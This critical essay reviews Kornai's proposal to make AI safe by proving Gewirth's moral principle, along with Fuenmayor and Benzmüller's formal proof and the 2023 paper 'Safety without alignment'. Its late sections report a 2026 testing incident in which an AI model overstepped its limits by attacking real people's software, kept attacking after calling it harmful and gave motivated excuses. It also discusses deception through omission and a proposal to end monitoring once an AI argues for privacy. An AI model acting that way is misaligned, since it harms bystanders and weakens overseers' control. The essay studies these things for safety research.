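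The same difference weakens Kornai's reply to Bostrom's Orthogonality Thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Kornai finds this largely true of humans, but says that a flawless version of Gewirth's argument would "trump" it for AGIs able to follow the reasoning. A proof of the PGC would show that an intelligent agent with murderous goals is inconsistent, but Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, and an inconsistent agent is still possible.

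### What a proof would leave unsolved

Kornai concedes much of this. In the last part of the paper he assumes that Gewirth's argument is flawless and asks what could still go wrong.

One danger is that AGIs might not recognise humans as PPAs. People who would never hurt a pet readily poison termites, and people have often denied their enemies rights by declaring them subhuman. Kornai suggests three remedies. Humanity could treat its own members better, for example by preventing famines. Engineers could build the ability to recognise agents so deeply into AGIs that an AGI would value it and not remove it. Or somebody could prove that every PPA ought to give the benefit of the doubt to anything that looks and acts like one.

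The engineering remedy brings back the problem of giving a machine the right values, which the method of bounds was supposed to avoid. For the third, Kornai says it isn't clear how to begin a proof. Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson published a precautionary argument of this type in 2000, but Kornai doesn't cite it.

He also concedes that agents can live with self-contradiction. The philosopher Robert Nozick had remarked that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can happily keep his old beliefs. Kornai's own example is a person who thinks "I know I shouldn't, but" before eating a slice of cheesecake. He doubts that anyone can build AGIs that are never in conflict with themselves, and recommends research on self-deception in both humans and machines.

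His hope for enforcement depends on an unproved theorem he called a "son of Lindström", after Lindström's 1969 theorem that no logic can be stronger than ordinary first-order logic without losing at least one of two useful properties. Under Kornai's theorem, any system of reasoning that outdid the one that proves the PGC would also have to prove the PGC. AGIs that respected the PGC would then have an evolutionary advantage, and would restrain any that did not. Kornai calls his remarks on this "rather speculative".

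It is hard to see how such a theorem could be both true and useful. If outdoing a system means proving everything it proves and more, the theorem is trivial, because the original system already proves the PGC. If it means proving more about a particular subject, the theorem seems to be false, because extra axioms about numbers can make a system better at arithmetic even if it cannot express the concept of a right. It is also not obvious that the AGI that can prove the most will be the one that survives.

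The scheme also requires powerful AGIs to protect humans from other AGIs, which goes beyond Kornai's summary of the PGC, "first, do no harm". He would need Gewirth's own, stronger version, which includes a duty to help others when helping does not require a comparable sacrifice.

Until such a theorem exists, he wants to keep AGIs inside theorem provers. He worries most about people who might join themselves to AGIs, perhaps surgically, to become more intelligent. He ends the paper by suggesting that the world may soon need a "Turing Police", an idea from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

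### Indecision and everyday algorithms

Kornai took up inner conflict more directly in *Euclidean automata* (2014), a short paper for a symposium on safe motivational systems. A Euclidean automaton is a finite automaton that reads measurements instead of symbols. Each of its states covers a region of possible measurements, and the regions may overlap. When a measurement falls in an overlap, the automaton's state depends on its previous state.

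His main example is a long wall whose colour changes imperceptibly from red to yellow. An observer moving along it must call each patch red or yellow. Kornai's automaton has four states and reads the wavelength of the light, from 720 nanometres at the red end to 570 at the yellow end. Coming from the red end, it outputs "red" until the wavelength falls to 590. On the way back, it outputs "yellow" until the wavelength reaches 620. Between 590 and 620, the same colour can produce either output. Kornai interprets this as a conflict between two good rules, to report what one sees and not to report a difference where one sees none.

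He uses the model to argue against the idea that an agent maximises a single utility function. If that idea were right, he says, conflict would come mainly from uncertainty and better information would resolve it, but most addicts already know they should quit. He also cites a 1945 paper by Warren McCulloch on rats deprived of both food and sex. The rats preferred sex to exploration, exploration to food, and food to sex. Because these preferences are circular, no assignment of numbers to the three options can represent them.

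The wall is weaker evidence than the rats, because a single utility function with a small penalty for changing one's answer would also delay the switch from red to yellow. Kornai reports no experiments with the automata, and the paper describes conflicted agents but doesn't show how to make them safe.

In an undated Emerj interview, *To Get Real with Artificial Intelligence, Take Off the Hollywood Fear Goggles*, Kornai describes a "two-pronged project" of automata that model indecision and "bounded AI". This matches the two 2014 papers. He places himself "squarely" in "the middle of the concern camp". Most of his examples are ordinary algorithms, such as those that trade shares, diagnose patients and steer cars. He fears a financial system that depends entirely on AI and an economy in which half the world's population has no work.

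Kornai also returned to the problem of recognition. In the 1970s, inmates at Folsom prison demanded the right not to be tear-gassed when guards moved them to their cells. Most people sympathise with the inmates but kill a colony of ants in the garden without hesitation. He wanted a mathematical theory that would let a machine tell the two cases apart.

### Early reception

The LessWrong post repeated the conference paper's requirement that a safety proof be short enough for humans to check. One commenter called this naive, arguing that too much caution can itself increase risk. Another thought Kornai's statement that "we are absolutely certain" of Sylow's theorem was a bad sign in a paper about risk. A third asked who would prove the theorem provers correct. Someone replied, but wasn't sure, that the core of such a program is short and that other checked programs can verify it.

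Müller's editorial summarised the paper in one sentence, as an argument that a sufficiently rational and autonomous machine "will necessarily come to understand what is moral". This leaves out Kornai's condition that somebody first has to prove Gewirth's argument formally. Müller also doubted that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, as much of the volume assumes. If it had none, Gewirth's argument would not apply to it, because step (1) requires a purpose.

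## A checked proof and "Safety without alignment", 2019 to 2026

Kornai had asked for a version of Gewirth's argument that a computer could check, and within five years he had one. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, two logicians at the Free University of Berlin, put their first version online in October 2018 and added a proof of a stronger principle in April 2019. Their 2019 paper, *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, explains how their version works.

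They used Isabelle, a proof checker for higher-order logic, in which a formula can range over all properties as well as all individuals. Inside it they built two further logics that the argument needs:

- José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic of conditional duties. People ought to keep their promises, but somebody who has broken one ought to apologise. Simpler logics of obligation run into paradoxes when one duty arises from the violation of another.
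- David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I". A sentence is valid in this logic if it is true for whoever says it. "I exist" is valid in this sense, although nobody had to exist. This suits Gewirth, who argues in the first person and claims that every agent must agree from its own standpoint.

In plain words, the proof runs as follows:

1. I act for some purpose, so I am an agent, and the purpose is good by my standards.
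2. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose at all, so they are a necessary good for me.
3. If something is a necessary good for an agent, and is possible, it ought to be the case. So I ought to have freedom and well-being.
4. Whatever ought to be the case ought also to be possible. So it ought to be possible for me to have them.
5. Something is possible exactly when nobody interferes with it. So nobody ought to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which is what a claim right to them means here.
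6. Nothing above depends on who "I" am, so every agent has this right.

Isabelle checks all this in under a second on an ordinary laptop. The formal proof fits on one page.

The work also exposed some gaps, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call minor. Gewirth hadn't stated the premises behind steps 3 and 5. For step 4 he relied on Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", which is too weak. If I ought to repay a loan, Kant's principle implies that I can repay it. The argument needs the claim that I *ought* to be able to repay it, and therefore that nobody ought to take the money from me first. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think this claim is closer to what Gewirth wrote.

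### Nine premises

Kornai had hoped to derive the PGC from logic with no further axioms. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller need nine, in addition to the rules of the logics they use. They call these axioms "meaning postulates", statements that spell out what words like "agent" and "good" mean, and Kornai could reply that such statements add nothing of substance. That is plausible for the premise that agents need freedom and well-being for any purpose, but much less so for the premise in step 3, which moves from what an agent needs to what ought to be. Gewirth's critics had rejected this move.

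The same premise also settles a second dispute by assumption. Critics had asked why an agent that claims rights for itself must honour the claims of others. The formal language has no way to mark whose standards an "ought" comes from. Step 3 therefore means that any agent's necessary goods ought to be realised, without qualification, whereas the critics would grant at most that, by that agent's own standards, they ought to be realised. Anyone who accepts the stronger statement has already accepted that other agents' needs count, so step 6 is trivial.

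The premise about interference is also odd, because the words "exactly when" imply that if an earthquake makes somebody's well-being impossible, some individual must be interfering with it. A more natural premise would be only that interference makes a thing impossible, but the proof uses the two-way version to replace "possible" with "nobody interferes".

Another premise makes agency essential to whoever has it, so anything that is an agent from its own perspective is an agent from everyone else's. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this as a kind of ability to recognise other agents. But the premise guarantees only that the others *are* agents, and an AGI could still fail to recognise this. It therefore does not address Kornai's worry that AGIs might see humans as humans see termites.

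To check that the premises don't contradict each other, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had a program search for a situation in which all of them are true. It found one with a single individual. This proves that the premises are consistent, but it doesn't show that they can all hold in a world where two agents interfere with each other.

So the computer verified that the PGC follows from these premises. An AGI could check every line and still reject step 3, or accept the whole argument and act against it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they aren't defending Gewirth's theory and that the merits of their work are "not tied to the validity of Kornai's claim". They called their work a first step towards assessing that claim, and planned to build the theory into virtual agents and study the agents' behaviour. That experiment would give much more direct evidence about Kornai's proposal than the proof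 does.

### The case against alignment

Kornai considered the formalisation complete, and *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) builds a research plan on it. Michael Bukatin was one of the critics Kornai had thanked in 2014, and Zsolt Zombori works on theorem provers that use machine learning. The paper presents the plan as an alternative to alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour or goals match human values or intentions. Companies were by then pursuing alignment largely by training models on people's ratings of their answers.

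"Safety without alignment" mainly objects that alignment has no well-defined target. People disagree about morality both within and between societies, and reconciling their views would take decades if not centuries, while AI is improving fast. This is a real difficulty, but philosophers disagree about the PGC too. Choosing it as the target would mean overruling the people who reject it, as would choosing any other set of values.

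They also object to what they call the "AI-as-slave paradigm", which they trace to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and to Norbert Wiener's 1960 advice to make sure that a machine's purpose is the one people really want. They quote the textbook *Semantics* (2019), where Kornai writes that humans easily controlled dogs and horses, but that human servants revolted again and again until people realised in 1863 that they should not try to enslave highly intelligent beings. With AGI, humans might end up as the slaves, and "designing them to be slaves is not a great way to start our relationship".

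This account oversimplifies the history. Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation in 1863, but other countries abolished slavery earlier or later. Slave societies also lasted for thousands of years despite revolts, so history doesn't show that it is impossible to keep intelligent beings enslaved. The moral point doesn't depend on this. Kornai and colleagues do believe that treating AI as a slave is wrong, but they expect moralising to have little effect, so they look for practical arguments.

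One argument in "Safety without alignment" is that human values suit beings who live once. A program that people can copy and restart may not care much about murder, and forcing it to care could cause trouble later. But humans can't be restarted, and a safety rule has to protect them whatever AIs want for themselves.

The better practical argument in "Safety without alignment" is that an agent gets better at escaping outside constraints as it becomes more capable. The paper therefore proposes basing safety on the agent's ability to reason, which grows stronger as the agent improves.

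Defenders of alignment can answer the complaint about the missing target by defining alignment more narrowly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it has been set. AISI was not replying to Kornai, but alignment in this sense needs no agreement on moral philosophy. A company can tell a model to stay out of other people's computers without first settling what is good. The definition doesn't answer the objection about slavery, since a slave also acts as somebody else intends. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether such limits hold as models improve.

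### Five hard problems

Kornai and colleagues list five problems. They think any safe system must at least be able to discuss these problems, or explain in words how it handles them, but they don't expect the system to solve them.

The "cheesecake problem", named after Kornai's 2014 example of eating a slice while knowing one shouldn't, is the problem of trading a short-term good against a long-term harm, or the reverse. A doctor who gives opiates to a patient in pain faces it, and so does a single agent with nobody else around. To reason about it, a system must represent what would follow from each action it might take. Kornai and colleagues suggest using modal logic, which treats the possible outcomes as "worlds" that an action makes accessible.

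The "vectorial preference problem" arises when a choice involves goods of different kinds. A treatment may help the lungs but damage the kidneys, and any way of weighing one against the other is usually arbitrary. The "common ground problem" arises when two well-meaning parties have different beliefs. If one parent wants the best private school money can buy and the other believes in free public education, a compromise would be a shoddy private school that neither wants.

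The "imperfect world problem" is about mistakes by users. The example is a program that ChatGPT wrote to delete every file in one folder that also appears in another. Kornai and his colleagues call the program correct, but warn that a user who enters the same folder twice would lose everything in it. They are right about that risk, but the program also fails when used as intended. It compares full paths, so it searches for "old/letter.txt" in a list that contains "new/letter.txt", finds no match and leaves the file alone. With most pairs of folders, it deletes nothing. The fact that three experts in computing and logic missed this error supports their point about robustness better than their own analysis does.

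"Hume's problem" matters most for Kornai's theory. David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". An AI might combine a part that reasons in discrete steps, like a theorem prover, with a part that maximises some quantity, like a drive. Kornai and colleagues ask which part should control the other. In humans, drives often override reason; for example, nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath. But people also volunteer for dangerous missions, so principles can sometimes override instinct. For the PGC to make an AGI safe, reason has to override the drives whenever the two conflict, and proving the PGC does not ensure that.

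### A sandbox and a dictionary

Kornai and colleagues don't say how to connect the two parts. They propose trying different designs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a system can act only by using theorem provers and can output only verified proofs. They would also restrict the system's access to the web. They note that such a system can't manufacture paperclips, the standard example of a harmless goal that leads to catastrophe when a powerful AI pursues it.

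Kornai and his coauthors think people should be able to read what passes between the system's parts. One approach they consider promising turns the states of a prover into vectors, so that learned guesses can influence the search for a proof, but people can't read these vectors directly. They want to translate them into 4lang with a method from machine translation. The word vectors of two languages form similar shapes, and a few hundred known translations are enough to work out how to rotate one shape onto the other. The remaining words then end up near their translations.

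The known translations for a machine would be analogies between bodies and hardware. 4lang defines pain as a bad sensation that injury causes, so a voltage outside safe limits, a memory error or a division by zero might count as pain.

This is the weakest part of the plan. Languages probably match because their speakers live in the same world and talk about similar things. A prover's states concern formulas, and there is no obvious reason they should have the shape of a human vocabulary. If they don't, the method will still attach a word to every state, but the words will be wrong.

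### Deception without lies

Even an accurate translation could mislead, for reasons Kornai had already given in *Deception by default* (2022), a short paper for a 2021 conference on the philosophy of AI. In it, he asks how an algorithm could deceive people without saying anything false.

His answer is that it can exploit defaults, the things people assume unless told otherwise. For example, people assume that a bird can fly unless they learn that it is a penguin. A company once released a video of its truck moving along a highway. Viewers assumed that the engine was running, but the truck was rolling downhill, and the company later pointed out that it had never said the engine was running. In general, a deceiver who wants people to believe a falsehood L finds some K from which they will infer L.

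Honest speakers do the same with truths. Nobody can state every relevant fact, so a recipe doesn't tell the cook to check the ingredients with a Geiger counter. Any AI that communicates well must therefore know which gaps people will fill and how. Kornai concludes that a rule against lying can work, at least up to a point, but that no rule can forbid misleading omissions, because the number of relevant facts is infinite.

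The argument is convincing about ability, but it creates a difficulty for Kornai's programme. 4lang is a dictionary of such defaults, so the tool that is supposed to make an AI readable would also teach it what to leave out. *Safety without alignment* doesn't address this.

The other difficulty concerns Bostrom's Orthogonality Thesis. Kornai says his analysis lends it "considerable support", because a deceiver needs a model of human beliefs and desires but doesn't have to share them. In 2014 he argued that a flawless version of Gewirth's proof would trump the thesis, and in the abstract of his book-chapter version he writes of "staving off some of the worst consequences". The two positions are compatible if the proof binds every agent that understands it. But an AGI that can model human desires without sharing them can presumably model moral reasoning in the same way, and explain Gewirth's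 argument perfectly without being moved by it.

### Pain, privacy and "players"

If a machine could feel pain, people would have duties towards it. Kornai and colleagues say that installing pain sensors is moral only if the system can avoid the pain, for example by managing its own memory. They accept that researchers will have to kill and rerun processes at first, and they want an ethics board as soon as a system can feel pain. They also admit they lack the security expertise to design any of this, and hope to attract people who have it.

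"Safety without alignment" compares reading an AGI's thoughts to using a baby monitor, and proposes that the AGI get privacy once it can argue cogently that it has a right to it. A current language model can write such an argument on request, so the test is either too easy or already passed. The test also fits poorly with the paper's demand for safeguards that strengthen as the agent improves, because the monitoring would end once the agent could argue well enough.

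Kornai was still applying the PGC to AI in April 2025, in the slides of a talk titled *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (Kornai 2025). He borrowed a distinction from computer games between players, who set their own goals, and non-player characters. He thought it wouldn't be hard to turn language models into players. According to him, players are easy to detect because they have to declare themselves, and by doing so they submit to the PGC. But a one-line program can print such a declaration, and a human infant can't make one. A declaration is also no evidence that the agent will keep to the principle.

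### Better proofs and worse conduct

To measure progress, Kornai and colleagues proposed a competition with four series of tasks:

1. **Formulas.** The system simplifies formulas, renames variables and predicts whether one formula implies another.
2. **Word problems.** It translates problems in English into formal language, from primary school level up to the International Mathematical Olympiad.
3. **Theorem proving.** It has to verify known results and discover new ones. For example, it might have to prove a given approximation for n!, or find one unaided.
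4. **Moral reasoning.** It translates moral problems, such as the five above, into a logic of obligation and reasons about them. Where ethicists disagree about which principle comes first, it would prove what follows from each ranking.

The mathematical series no longer look hard. In 2014, Kornai's example of a machine-checked theorem was Sylow's, at 350 lines. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines in the language of the proof checker Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude couldn't have entered the competition, which was to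 exclude closed systems, but its part in the proof leaves little doubt that machines can do this kind of work. Moral reasoning is harder to score because the five problems have no agreed answers.

Kornai and colleagues expect such progress to make AI safer. Developers often speak of an "alignment tax", the performance a system loses when they make it safe. *Safety without alignment* predicts a "safety dividend" instead, because a more rational system will be both more capable and safer. This prediction relies on Kornai's 2014 paper, where it depended on the unproved "son of Lindström" theorem.

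An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how much reasoning and conduct can differ. AISI was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

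Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in simulation and gave the model increasing evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the test. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, regardless of the evidence. When they explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models they tested also frequently attacked after saying that it would cause harm, though for some of them the gap between what they said and what they did depended on the wording of the question.

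The researchers weren't testing Kornai's theory and didn't make the comparison themselves, but their result resembles his cheesecake problem, and the model's excuses resemble Hume's. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about whether the target was real, all favouring the conclusion that it was simulated, which would have allowed the attack. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model starts from the conclusion that suits the task.

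None of this refutes Kornai's claim, which is about fully rational agents that can follow a flawless proof of the PGC. Mythos 5 reasoned badly, and he could say his theory predicts bad conduct from bad reasoning. But that defence makes the claim less useful. Claude helped find a proof that passed the strictest checking, while Mythos 5, also a Claude model, made poor excuses for an attack. The results may come from different models, but they suggest that skill at proof doesn't guarantee honest reasoning about one's own actions. A system could therefore complete all the mathematical series in the sandbox and still behave like Mythos 5 outside it.

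The safety dividend is easier to test because it predicts a trend, but the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the replayed incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

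The incident is better evidence for the sandbox than for the dividend. A system with no internet connection that could output only verified proofs could not have attacked anyone's software, whatever it thought about their rights. It also could not have done most of the work people now use AI for.
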